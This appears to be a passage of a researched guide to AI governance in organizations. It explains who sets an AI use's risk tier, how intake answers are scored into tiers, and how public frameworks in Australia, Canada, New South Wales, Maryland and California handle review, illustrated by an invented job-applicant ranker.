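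The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or systems with similar autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for Microsoft's customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft doesn't report how many uses the team stopped or changed, so we can't judge from these figures how strict the process is.

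Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives an example of what reviewers can ask for. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings. The review identified several key risks, including that a draft would not match the findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked any draft from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had reviewed it and signed off. The team also added a way to report problems and documented the tool's limits. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview.

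By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a success, and it may be one, but the acceptance rate would also include any wrong drafts that tired radiologists accepted. Microsoft also chose which case to publish. Still, the high-risk label did lead to specific changes in the product, which is the main reason to have such a label.

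Microsoft has specialists review such cases rather than having its top committee decide each one. The president and the chief technology officer lead that committee, the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its vice presidents are accountable for how their own groups follow the rules. This makes sense at Microsoft's size. If the manager's company sent every hard case to a committee that met four times a year, she could wait three months for an answer.

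Screening lets senior people spend their time on the cases that need judgment, and lets a lawyer and a recruiter discuss the same case together. It typically fails when someone screens out a use too early and the committee never sees it. When Microsoft adopts another company's AI application for its own use, for example, the team that wants to deploy it assesses whether it is a Sensitive Use. If the team wrongly decides that it isn't, the case doesn't reach the specialists. In practice, the person who screens sets the tier for nearly every use, so the committee should regularly read a few of the cases that didn't reach it.

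Committees can also make it unclear who is responsible. If eleven people approved the ranker, each can assume that one of the other ten checked the fairness test. It is better for the committee to set the tier and the conditions, and for one named executive to sign the risk acceptance.

### One executive decides

In many companies the manager would ask the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT and usually controls the software budget. The CIO reads the provider's material, perhaps asks a lawyer, and decides in one step whether to buy the ranker and how much checking it needs. Some public bodies also give one official a central role, as US federal agencies do with their chief AI officers.

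The audit firm Schellman surveyed more than 500 leaders of US companies for *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026). It found that 42% of organizations left decisions on buying and adopting AI to the CIO or head of IT, 16% to a chief data or AI officer and 10% to the chief executive.

A single decision-maker is quick, and everyone knows whom to ask. In a company of 60 people, there may be no one else with the time or knowledge. Small companies do seem more likely to work this way. Organizations with less than $100 million in annual revenue made up 20% of IAPP's sample, but 37% of those where AI governance reported to the chief executive.

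However, a CIO who has promised the board savings from AI has as much reason as the manager to see the ranker as low risk, and fewer people can overrule him. Schellman argues that this leaves no second function able to challenge the decision. Boards are a weak check because only 54% of the organizations regularly reported on AI governance to their board or an equivalent body. Only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks of AI from other companies, such as the ranker. Schellman sells audits and gains if companies worry about this, but its argument about incentives does not depend on its numbers.

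Schellman recommends keeping one accountable executive and having IT, security, legal, procurement and the business units contribute what they know. This helps because a CIO, for example, may know little about discrimination in hiring. But the CIO can still ignore the advice without anyone noticing. A small company can fix this at little expense by having someone outside the CIO's department, such as the lawyer, set the tier, while the CIO decides whether to accept the residual risk. A CIO who wants to lower the tier then has to explain why in a note to the chief executive.

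### How banks separate a model's owner from its validators

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer than most companies, because they use statistical models to decide on loans and estimate losses. US regulators issued guidance on managing the risk of these models in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They also withdrew several related documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models among them. Bank policies that still cite the old documents need updating.

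The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The agencies say these experts need the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to bring about a change. These three requirements are also a good test for anyone who reviews AI uses. A junior analyst in the privacy office may have the expertise and independence, but she isn't providing effective challenge if the head of personnel can simply dismiss her objections.

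At a bank, developers build and test the model, often drawing on the business knowledge of the staff who will use it. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. They generally do this before anyone uses the model. If an urgent need forces the bank to start early, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. Internal audit evaluates whether the whole process is rigorous and whether staff follow the policy, usually without repeating the earlier work.

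The agencies warn about conflicts of interest between the reporting lines of development and validation, but they also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on the organization chart. A bank may therefore arrange its departments as it likes, provided its validators are free to object. This leaves some room for abuse, because examiners can check an organization chart more easily than they can tell whether a validator felt free to object.

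The guidance sorts models by materiality, which combines how much the bank's decisions depend on a model with how important the model's purpose is. Material models get thorough oversight, while the bank may only need to record and monitor immaterial ones. The agencies don't specify who judges materiality. If a model's owner decides that it is immaterial, the validators may never examine it closely, so a careful bank would have them confirm every such decision.

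The agencies expect the guidance to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI, which they describe as new and quickly changing, and tell banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for them. The OCC's framework for examiners now partly covers these systems.

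The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If the manager worked at a bank, a tool that ranks job applicants by statistical score could count as a model. But the bank could reasonably call it immaterial, because it affects no loan portfolio and serves no regulatory requirement. That judgment would give little weight to the harm to rejected applicants. Other organizations can copy how banks divide the roles, but they need different criteria for uses that affect people.

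### What surveys show about committees and ownership

Several organizations have surveyed companies about AI governance, and their figures look contradictory until one compares the questions.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, spring 2024 | Does the organization have a committee that deals with AI, alone or among other topics? | 39% yes |
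| IAPP | The same people | To whom does the most senior AI governance employee report? | General counsel 23%, chief executive 17%, CIO 14% |
| Gartner | 1,808 executives, June 2024 | Does the organization have an AI board? | 55% yes |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, 2026 | Who bears ultimate responsibility for AI? | Board or executives 28%, CIO or chief technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13%, don't know 20% |
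| Schellman | More than 500 US business leaders, 2026 | Who decides on buying and adopting AI? | CIO or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% |

The two figures for committees come from different kinds of samples. Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, polled attendees of one of its webinars, which the trade publication EC MEA reports was about assessing the cost, risk and value of AI. Executives who sign up for such a webinar are more likely than most to work for companies that already use AI and have a board for it. IAPP's sample included organizations that used no AI, and only 9% of those had a committee. Among the organizations that did use AI, about half had one, depending on the kind of use. After allowing for the difference in samples, the gap between the two surveys is probably a few percentage points. Both surveys are more than two years old.

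Neither figure shows that committees improve decisions. IAPP found that organizations with a committee were less likely to report problems such as an unclear mandate, but a company whose leaders take AI governance seriously would probably have both a committee and a clear mandate. IAPP also notes that larger and growing programs tend to have committees.

The ownership figures also come from different survey questions. IAPP asked about a reporting line, and a general counsel can receive quarterly reports without rating any uses. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, asked who would be ultimately responsible, and a fifth of its respondents didn't know. That is worrying because their jobs include checking such things, though some of them may work far from the executives who know.

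ISACA's results also seem to conflict with Schellman's. Schellman writes that in most organizations where one executive decides on AI purchases, that executive is also accountable if the tool causes trouble. In ISACA's poll, only 18% thought the CIO or chief technology officer would be responsible. Schellman asked US business leaders and ISACA asked specialists around the world, which may explain part of the difference. Many executives who buy AI tools may also disagree with the staff who audit those tools about who would be held responsible.

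All of these are self-reports, and people tend to rate their own organizations generously. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 74% of leaders thought their company could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27% called their governance program fully mature.

Newer IAPP results don't update the committee figure. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) surveyed more than 600 IAPP members between April and June 2025 for *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, but IAPP's public summary has no number for committees. In IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 leaders in privacy, AI governance and related fields picked their top three risks from a list of 22, which doesn't show who decides that a use is high risk.

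None of the questions in the table covers who sets a use's risk tier. A company could have a committee, report to the general counsel and leave purchases to the CIO, while the personnel manager rated her own use "low" on a form that nobody read. Anyone who wants to know how a particular company decides should pick a few recent uses and ask who chose the tier, who could have changed it, and whether anyone has ever changed one.

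## How answers on a form become a risk tier

Whoever sets the tier takes the answers someone wrote on an intake form and applies a rule, written or unwritten, to turn them into a single rating such as "medium". Two companies could ask the manager the same questions about her applicant ranker, get the same answers and still put it in different tiers, because they combine the answers differently.

### Seven criteria and the questions that test them

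| Criterion | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Effect on people | Whose job, money, health, liberty or access to a service could change because of an output? |
| Sensitivity of data | What is the most sensitive information the system can read, including information it doesn't need? |
| Who sees the output | Does the output stay with trained staff, or does it reach customers or the public? |
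| What the system does without a person | What happens to a case that no employee opens? |
| Whether an error can be undone | How would anyone discover a wrong result, and could the organization still correct it by then? |
| Legal exposure | Does a law name this use or attach duties to it? |
| Scale | How many people does the system affect in a month, and would one fault hit all of them? |

The wording needs care. Many forms ask whether a person makes the final decision, but nearly every owner can answer yes. Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, studied automated systems that government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales were using or developing. In the survey behind their data, people made the final decision in the overwhelming majority of cases. It is more useful to ask what happens to a case that no employee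 opens. (US federal agencies ask instead whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision.)

Who sees the output and whom it affects are also separate questions. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyzes videos of job interviews, which creates additional risks if the company shares the analysis externally. The applicant ranker would rate low on this criterion because only recruiters see its scores. But it still affects every applicant, so a form that covers only who sees the output would miss the people the tool could harm most.

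Whether an error can be undone depends partly on time. The company can reconsider a rejected applicant only if somebody notices the mistake before it fills the job. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* makes reversibility part of severity, and rates limited, reversible harm to people's access to a service as "minor". The Government of Canada asks about both the duration and the reversibility of a decision when assessing impact.

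The seven questions deliberately leave out how advanced the software is. Bello y Villarino and colleagues judged that 49 of the New South Wales systems posed a potentially elevated risk under the state's criteria. Of these, 29 did not meet the EU's definition of AI, many because they followed fixed rules. One was a partly automated decision tree that helps classify prison inmates. An organization that sends only AI through intake would never assign such a system a risk tier, however good its criteria.

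Agents need further criteria, such as what they have permission to change.

### Rules for combining the answers

Some organizations keep a list of uses they presume to be high risk, as the EU does in Annex III. In New South Wales, a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services counts as high risk and goes to a review committee, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. A list is quick to apply and leaves an enthusiastic owner little room to argue. But it covers only the uses its writers thought of, and the results depend heavily on the wording of each entry.

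Bello y Villarino and colleagues provide a rough measure of this. One researcher classified the systems by the EU's list and again by the state's 2024 framework, under which a "yes" to any of six questions marked a system as potentially of elevated risk. The questions covered topics including influence on official decisions, sensitive data and the ability to act without a person. Of the 104 systems with a clear answer under both schemes, the EU's list flagged 35 and the state's questions flagged 43, but only 25 were flagged by both, so 28 would have faced extra scrutiny under one scheme and not the other. The researcher worked from short descriptions and may have misjudged some systems.

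The state's six questions were a yes-or-no version of the highest-answer rule, under which the worst single answer sets the tier. Under this rule, harmless answers can't offset a serious danger, and the owner can see which answer caused the result. But on a long form, almost any use will get at least one bad answer, and a committee that receives too many cases will start to skim them. The rule also misses risks that accumulate, because a use with a middling answer on every criterion stays in the middle tier even if the combination is worse than any one answer.

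A weighted average takes every answer into account. The organization gives each criterion a weight, multiplies it by the score, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. The organization can then distinguish between uses in the same tier and adjust a weight that turns out to be wrong. But an average lets good answers offset a bad one, and the weights are opinions, which a result with two decimal places can make look like measurements.

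Canada's questionnaire for automated decision systems adds up weighted points and expresses the sum as a percentage of the maximum, which has the same effect as an average. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, of which data accounts for 55, impact for 52 and the type of decision for only 8. A project with the worst possible answers on both impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 of 169, or 36%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score zero on everything else, but a system that makes grave decisions with ordinary data could be rated lower than most people would expect.

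The Canadian government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, a team that knows little about its system therefore gets a lower score than a team that has found the problems. The Australian rule for uncertain cases is to choose the higher rating, and it is the better one to copy. Canada reduces the problem by requiring a second assessment before the system goes into production, when the team should know more.

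Likelihood-by-severity grids are common in risk management. For each possible harm, an assessor picks how likely it is and how bad it would be, then reads the rating off the grid. The grid below comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of a draft that Australian agencies piloted in 2024.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
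| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The grid makes people consider how often something might go wrong, which the other rules tend to leave out. It also sensibly never rates a major or severe harm as low risk, however rare the assessor thinks it is. But for a new use, the likelihood is mostly a guess. The manager might call discrimination by the ranker against some applicants a major consequence. The risk is then high if she thinks it "possible" and medium if she thinks it "unlikely", but she has no data for choosing between the two words before she has used the ranker.

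The last method is to let an experienced reviewer read the answers and decide. A reviewer can notice things that nobody put on the form, such as a plan to halve the company's recruiting staff. But reviewers differ in their judgments, they may struggle to explain a decision a year later, and a senior executive can pressure them. Piorkowski and colleagues add that no single role is likely to know enough about a whole AI system. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewer raise a tier alone, with a written reason, but require a second signature to lower one.

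Organizations can also combine these methods. New South Wales has since redesigned its framework with Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. According to CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI*, the new version first applies rules that treat some uses as high risk by default, such as those where harm could be irreversible. It then checks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no way for people to seek redress. Another layer is meant to catch high risks the rules missed. Finally, it calculates a score and compares it with the earlier results, because a mismatch may point to an unusual case that needs an expert.

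CSIRO reports that the designers tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases and that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. The result is encouraging, but only 20 of these were reference cases with a known rating, and the test was not independent because CSIRO helped design the framework. According to iTnews, in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state's Office for AI expects the redesign to cut the time for an assessment from days to less than 30 minutes.

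### An invented example with two results

In this invented example, the manager's company scores each use from 1 (little risk) to 5 (great risk) on six criteria. It leaves out legal exposure, because a law either covers a use or doesn't, and the lawyers handle that separately. A use with an average score below 2.5 is low risk, from 2.5 to 3.5 is medium, and above 3.5 is high. Under the highest-answer rule, any score of 4 or 5 makes the use high risk.

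The manager writes on her form that "a person reviews every result", and the company scores the ranker's independence as 2. A reviewer then finds that the recruiters open only the 20 top-ranked of 600 applications, and changes the score to 5.

| Criterion | Weight | Score from the form | Score after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
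| Who sees the output | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| What the system does without a person | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether an error can be undone | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Scale | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total, divided by 12 | | 37 ÷ 12 = 3.08 | 46 ÷ 12 = 3.83 |
| Tier by weighted average | | Medium | High |
| Tier by highest answer | | High | High |

Based on the form alone, averaging the answers gives medium and taking the highest answer gives high. The average is lower because five unremarkable answers pull down the 5 for the effect on people. After the check, the average also gives high, so one sentence on the form had kept the ranker's average out of the top tier.

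The tier also depends on the weights. If all six criteria counted equally, the average would be 2.83 before the check and 3.33 after it, so the ranker would stay medium even though no person read the applications of 580 applicants. Before adopting a scoring rule, a company should test it on a few uses whose tier everyone agrees on.

### Why the answer about human review needs checking

The manager filling out the form can check most of her answers against a contract or a data sheet, but she can't check whether a person will review every result, because that depends on how busy employees will behave months from now. Her answer may be true in the first week and become false by the tenth, even if the software hasn't changed, and nothing would prompt anyone to correct the form.

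Human review also tends to affect other scores. If recruiters really read every application, they would catch errors in time, so an assessor might also lower the score for how hard errors are to undo. In the guide by Kaganovich and Chuvakin, human approval moves a system from "critical" to "moderate" on their autonomy scale. They warn that people may rubber-stamp convincing outputs, and that a system is "effectively autonomous, regardless of the UI" if the reviewer lacks the competence or time to assess its outputs.

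There is reason to doubt the manager's answer. She wanted the ranker because her staff could not read all the applications. At five minutes each, 600 applications take a recruiter 50 hours, and the reviewer can ask the manager where those hours will come from. Once the ranker is running, its logs may show how many low-ranked applications anyone opened and how often recruiters departed from the ranking. If they almost never depart from it, either the ranker is very good or nobody is really reviewing its rankings, and someone should read a sample of the rejected applications to find out which.

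### The Australian tool from start to finish

One public example is the Australian government's impact assessment tool, which combines a grid with the highest-answer rule and rates inherent and residual risk separately. Agencies have until December 15, 2026 to start assessing every use covered by the government's AI policy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency.

An agency that wanted to buy the manager's ranker would first check whether the policy covers it. The policy covers any use that meets at least one of several criteria, such as being able to cause more than insignificant harm. The ranker meets at least one, because it uses personal data. The policy excludes incidental uses such as grammar checks.

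The assessing officer then rates eight kinds of risk. For each one, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence, finds the rating in a grid and explains it in writing. The agency tells officers to consider misuse and system failure as well as normal operation, and to take account of marginalized groups whose experience they may not share. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall inherent rating. If the officer rated discrimination high and the other seven risks low, the overall rating would be high.

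The Digital Transformation Agency's *Use case review and next steps* explains the summary that ends a full assessment of a medium-risk or high-risk use. The officer lists every risk that started as medium or high, describes the safeguards, explains how they changed each rating and chooses an overall residual rating. A use with a high inherent rating still needs a new or existing governance body, even if the officer concludes that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low.

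The tool lets the accountable use-case owner also serve as the assessing officer or the approving officer. The manager who wants to buy the software could therefore approve a colleague's low rating of it, and no board would see the rating. An agency can prevent this by adding its own rule that the owner never approves the rating.

Staff from 21 agencies tested an earlier draft between September and November 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that they assessed 43 uses, of which 22 ended at the first stage as low risk and only two rated high. This was partly because most of the uses were simple and at an early stage. The agency also acknowledges that some staff may have rated a use low because they did not know enough about AI risks to recognize an elevated one. Nobody finished all the steps of the longer assessment, so the pilot provided little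 evidence about how the later sections work.

### Why a promised safeguard should not lower the tier

The 2024 draft told officers to rate each risk after considering safeguards, including ones that were only planned. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* says this made the ratings more likely to be subjective or inconsistent, because officers had to judge both the risk and how well the safeguards would work. When the survey asked whether any part was particularly challenging, 43% of the 23 responses mentioned the risk assessment. The agency then switched the first rating to inherent risk.

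Rating the residual risk first also lets a system skip review because of a promised safeguard that the review would have tested. If an assessor believes the manager's promise that recruiters will read 50 rejected applications a week, the assessor lowers the likelihood of discrimination from "possible" to "unlikely", and the ranker drops from high to medium risk without going to the board.

The method also gives managers a reason to overstate their safeguards. A manager who admits that her safeguards are untested keeps the high rating and gets the full review, but she could get the light one by confidently describing safeguards that don't exist yet.

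The Australian agency's draft guidance let a team avoid the longer assessment by changing the use's scope, function or risk controls until every risk rated low. The current guidance drops risk controls from that list. Limiting the ranker to sorting applications by date would still lower its rating, but adding a paragraph about human review should not.

In Canada, safeguards can slightly reduce a project's risk score. The required measures don't lower its impact level, but the questionnaire also has 41 questions about mitigation. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for these, the government deducts 15% from its risk score. A project with 95 of the 169 risk points is at 56%, which is Level III. With the deduction it has about 81 points, or 48%, and falls to Level II. The deduction changes a project's level only near a threshold. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment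 Results* for an employment insurance system record 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, but the project was already at Level I, where the government requires no peer review.

Tiering on inherent risk can treat careful and careless designs alike, which gives teams less reason to design carefully. The line between a safeguard and the use itself is also blurry. A recruiter who reads every application could be seen as a control on the ranker or as part of how the company hires. Because the Australian definition counts existing controls, the manager could present the recruiters' reading as standard practice and still get the lower rating.

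New South Wales deals with this by separating two kinds of risk. Intrinsic risks would exist even if a person or ordinary software did the task, and include the purpose of the use, how irreversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Design risks, such as how independently the system acts, come from choices the team can change. CSIRO explains that the designers also asked about underlying conditions rather than "Have you used X safeguard?" The manager would have to describe what happens to a low-ranked application, which is harder to embellish than a tick beside "human oversight".

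Kaganovich and Chuvakin propose a stricter test, under which a control counts in the risk rating only if software can verify it. Taken literally, this would exclude most human review, because software can record that a recruiter opened an application but not that she thought about it. The test is still a sensible default. A company could count a control, and apply the lower tier, only once it has records of the control working.

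The residual rating is still useful to the executive who signs the risk acceptance, but someone independent should check that the safeguards exist before the executive signs.

### How often two assessors agree

If two assessors rate the same use differently, its tier depends partly on who assesses it. Bello y Villarino and colleagues measured such disagreement as a check on their own work. A second researcher applied the New South Wales criteria to a random sample of 34 of the systems, rating each as elevated risk, not elevated risk, or impossible to tell. The two researchers agreed on 18 of the 34 (53%), compared with the roughly one third expected if they had picked at random.

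They call this a reasonable degree of consistency, which seems generous because agreement was less than a third of the way from chance to perfect. But most of the disagreements were mild. In 12 of the 16, one researcher couldn't tell, often because the description left out something the other knew about the system. A real assessor could have asked the system's owner. In the other four, one researcher answered yes and the other no.

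Three of those four were chatbots, including one that planned visitors' itineraries, and the fourth was a system that refunds motorists part of their road tolls. The first researcher thought the chatbots' answers were too narrow to do much harm, but the second thought their ability to act alone made them risky. The state's new framework settles some such cases by automatically treating a public chatbot as high risk if it collects sensitive personal information or influences the advice people get. Whether a suggested itinerary counts as advice is still open to argument.

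Another system, used for processing wills, relied on a risk assessment to decide which documents a senior employee should examine. The second researcher rated it as elevated because it influenced an official decision. The first was unsure because the senior employee still made the decision. People could easily disagree about the applicant ranker in the same way, since the question is again how much weight to give the person at the end of the process.

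The study does not establish how often two trained reviewers in one company would agree, because its researchers were outsiders working from short descriptions and its sample was small. A company can measure its own agreement in an afternoon by giving two reviewers the same 20 old forms, with the original tiers removed, and comparing the results. If they often disagree on one question, such as whether a person really reviews the output, the company should rewrite that question before adjusting any weights.

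## The review from first request to repeat review

Rating a use is one step in a review that starts before anyone fills in a form and continues for as long as the organization uses the system. Organizations name and combine the steps differently, but a full review has roughly the nine below. Someone judging an existing process can check old records for most of the signs of failure.

| Step | Who acts | What they write down | How failure shows |
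|---|---|---|---|
| Find the uses | Central team, with IT and purchasing | An inventory entry for each use | Someone comes across a live use that the inventory lacks |
| Intake | Use-case owner | The purpose, the data, the people affected and what happens without a person | Forms describe the product and leave out the task |
| First tier | Reviewer | The tier and the reason for it | Reviewers almost never change the tier that owners propose |
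| Routing | Reviewer, or software that applies a rule | The type of review, the person in charge and the date | Cases wait with nobody's name beside them |
| Specialist review | Lawyers, testers, security staff and someone who knows the work | Findings, test results and disagreements | Reports repeat the provider's sales material |
| Decision | Committee or executive | Approval, limits or refusal, with reasons | The committee has never limited or refused anything |
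| Conditions | Use-case owner, with a reviewer checking | Each condition, who must meet it and by when | Conditions are still open after launch |
| Risk acceptance | Named executive | The residual risk, a signature and an expiry date | The signature is later than the launch, or the signer has left |
| Repeat review | Use-case owner and reviewer | What has changed and whether the tier still fits | This year's text is identical to last year's |

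### Finding the uses

Reviewers can only rate the uses they know about. Asking every department can uncover the others, but California's results show that much depends on how the question is asked. A 2023 state law requires agencies to report their high-risk automated decision systems every year. These are systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about jobs or criminal justice. In the first round, nearly 200 state bodies reported having none, according to CalMatters (2025), although the state was using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit crimes again.

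The second round found six systems in use. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison service had used one of them for at least a decade. State officials credited closer questioning of the agencies for the discoveries. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists the questions, including whether anyone has enabled or used the automated features and whether staff act on the output immediately or weigh it in a longer review.

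The only interviews the department describes are with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of those agencies then decided that their systems did not meet the definition and withdrew their answers. Interviews like these can lead to an entry being removed but will seldom uncover a missing one, so a company that reuses the questions should also ask them in a few of its own departments that answered "none".

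According to the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Inventory*, the state identifies AI systems through a yearly inventory of its software and sends every new AI product it buys or develops through intake. This works well for purchases but less well for free tools and for AI features that vendors add to software the state already owns.

### Uses that never reach intake

Surveys suggest that many employees use AI tools their employer did not provide. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People may underreport this behavior, so the true shares may be higher, although the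 44% presumably includes trivial breaches.

Gallup, which does not sell AI governance software, surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Half of them used AI at work at least occasionally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, but only 41% said their organization had integrated AI. Even if all of that 41% used AI, at least 9% of employees used it in organizations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. Some of them may not have known about their employer's adoption. HR Dive reports that when Gallup found a similar gap earlier, it suggested that some employees used personal tools or did not know their employer's AI strategy.

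A less solid figure comes from an MIT study, which found that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees in over 90% of companies regularly used personal ones (Fortune, 2025). The study drew on a survey of 153 senior leaders and interviews with 52 organizations, and a large company can count toward the 90% with only a few such employees.

Some of this use involves data a reviewer would want to know about. Thomson Reuters cites a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 43% of AI users had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

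Vendors can also create a gap in review by adding AI features that nobody requested. Suppose the manager's company already owns software that stores job applications, and the vendor adds a "best matches" tab that ranks applicants. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) found similar cases in interviews with critical infrastructure staff, who described AI features that appeared in business tools without a formal risk assessment. They also described colleagues who used "approved technology with data they have approved access to" for purposes that nobody had assessed.

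In April and May, Schellman (2026) surveyed only firms with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue, and it did not weight the answers, so we can learn little about small firms from its figures on third-party AI. One in three organizations named vendor or third-party AI as a top concern, while 69% were confident that they could govern AI inside tools they had not built. Some of that confidence may be unwarranted, although Schellman considers 69% low. Schellman also points out that vendors rarely disclose which AI their tools contain, and a company can hardly govern a feature it doesn't know about.

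The documents that vendors publish do not help much. LaCasse, writing for IAPP, describes DataGrail's review of the data protection assessments of 2,400 popular business software providers that advertise AI features. DataGrail found that 63.6% did not properly disclose the AI used by their subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data for them. DataGrail sells privacy software and benefits from such a result, but it based the finding on documents rather than opinions.

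Maryland's rules show how hard it is to write a good policy for AI features that vendors add. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Request Software or Technology* lets agencies use AI features added to approved software if they follow the state's AI policy. The department's policy, *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy* (2025), requires agencies to send any "new or modified" AI use through intake. An employee who reads only the request page could start ranking applicants with a new AI feature without going through intake. A company could avoid the conflict by letting staff use a new feature for tasks it has already approved and requiring intake for every new task. It could also require vendors by contract to announce AI features and deliver them switched off.

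### Intake and the first tier in Maryland

A Maryland employee who wants to use AI first emails the state's IT department, explains why the request involves AI and attaches any documents. The department then sends a form, on which the employee describes the purpose, expected benefits and measures of success, and proposes one of four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal). Anyone who is unsure should ask the department or choose the higher tier. The department checks the proposed tier against a matrix based on the sensitivity of the data and the effect on people. Each agency appoints an AI lead, who guides its requests through the process. Neither the policy nor the request page specifies who decides if the agency and the department disagree about the tier.

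A reviewer has to notice when the details of a request may contradict its risk rating, as in the department's own example. An imagined agency requests a public chatbot and rates it as limited risk because it uses only public and internal data. But the same request lists "accessing records" among the services the chatbot would streamline. If those are people's personal records, the data are confidential, and the state's policy treats systems that use confidential data as high-risk.

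The department also suggests that employees have Gemini, Google's AI model, write the request. This saves time, but a well-written form no longer shows that the employee has thought about the answers. A short phone call asking the employee what happens on an ordinary day is a better test.

Maryland publishes the results in *Maryland AI Use Cases*, a list by agency that gives a system, a title and a description for each use but no risk tier. Many titles don't match their descriptions, so anyone who screened the list by title would investigate the wrong entries. One board's meeting transcription tool, for example, is titled "Predictive Healthcare Analytics". The list also shows that the state is looking for unapproved use, since two departments planned to find out which employees, or how many, were using ChatGPT.

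### Routing by risk, novelty and readiness

After the first tier, someone has to decide what kind of review the use gets. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) propose that software route each request based on how much damage a failure could do, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards in place. They work at BCG, which sells advice on AI to the kind of company that would adopt the model.

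| Lane | What it covers | Time | Expected share | BCG's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Common uses with low inherent risk | Hours | At least 75% | An assistant that summarizes meetings and drafts follow-up emails |
| Trust but verify | Higher but familiar risks with proven safeguards | Days | Up to 20% | Extending an approved customer chatbot to a new product line |
| Strategic review | High or novel risks | Not given | 5% to 15% | An assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans |
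| Prohibited | Risks the company will not accept | None | Not given | An agent that changes customer accounts without approval |

The applicant ranker would go to strategic review, because people could miss out on jobs if it failed and the company has never used such a tool. The company would start using the meeting assistant the same day and would still record it in its inventory.

The shares are estimates, and Mills and colleagues give no client data to support them. They expect fewer strategic reviews over time, as companies build up proven safeguards and more uses move into the fast lane. This saves effort, but a use can then get a lighter review even though it is no less harmful. Suppose the company approves a ranker for office jobs and a year later wants one for warehouse jobs. The second request is familiar and comes with ready-made safeguards, so it could pass in days. If the only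 evidence that the first ranker worked is that nobody complained, the company would be repeating a use it never properly checked. The company should therefore define "proven" before it builds the fast lane, for example by requiring test results from the earlier use.

### How many high ratings a committee can handle

In an invented example, the manager's company gets 400 requests a year, and its committee can properly study 8 a month, or 96 a year. If requests arrive evenly, the company can rate up to 24% of them high risk before a queue forms.

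| Share rated high | New cases a month | Cases waiting after a year | Wait for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 0 | None |
| 24% | 8 | 0 | None |
| 30% | 10 | 24 | 3 months |
| 40% | 13.3 | 64 | 8 months |

The practical limit is lower because requests come in bunches and approved uses come back for repeat review. Suppose each high-risk use stays in service for three years and gets two repeat reviews, each taking half as long as the first. Each use then takes the time of two full reviews, so the committee can take on only 48 new cases a year, or 12% of requests. This is within BCG's range of 5% to 15%, but a company that plans for 15% without counting repeat reviews would have a queue by the third year.

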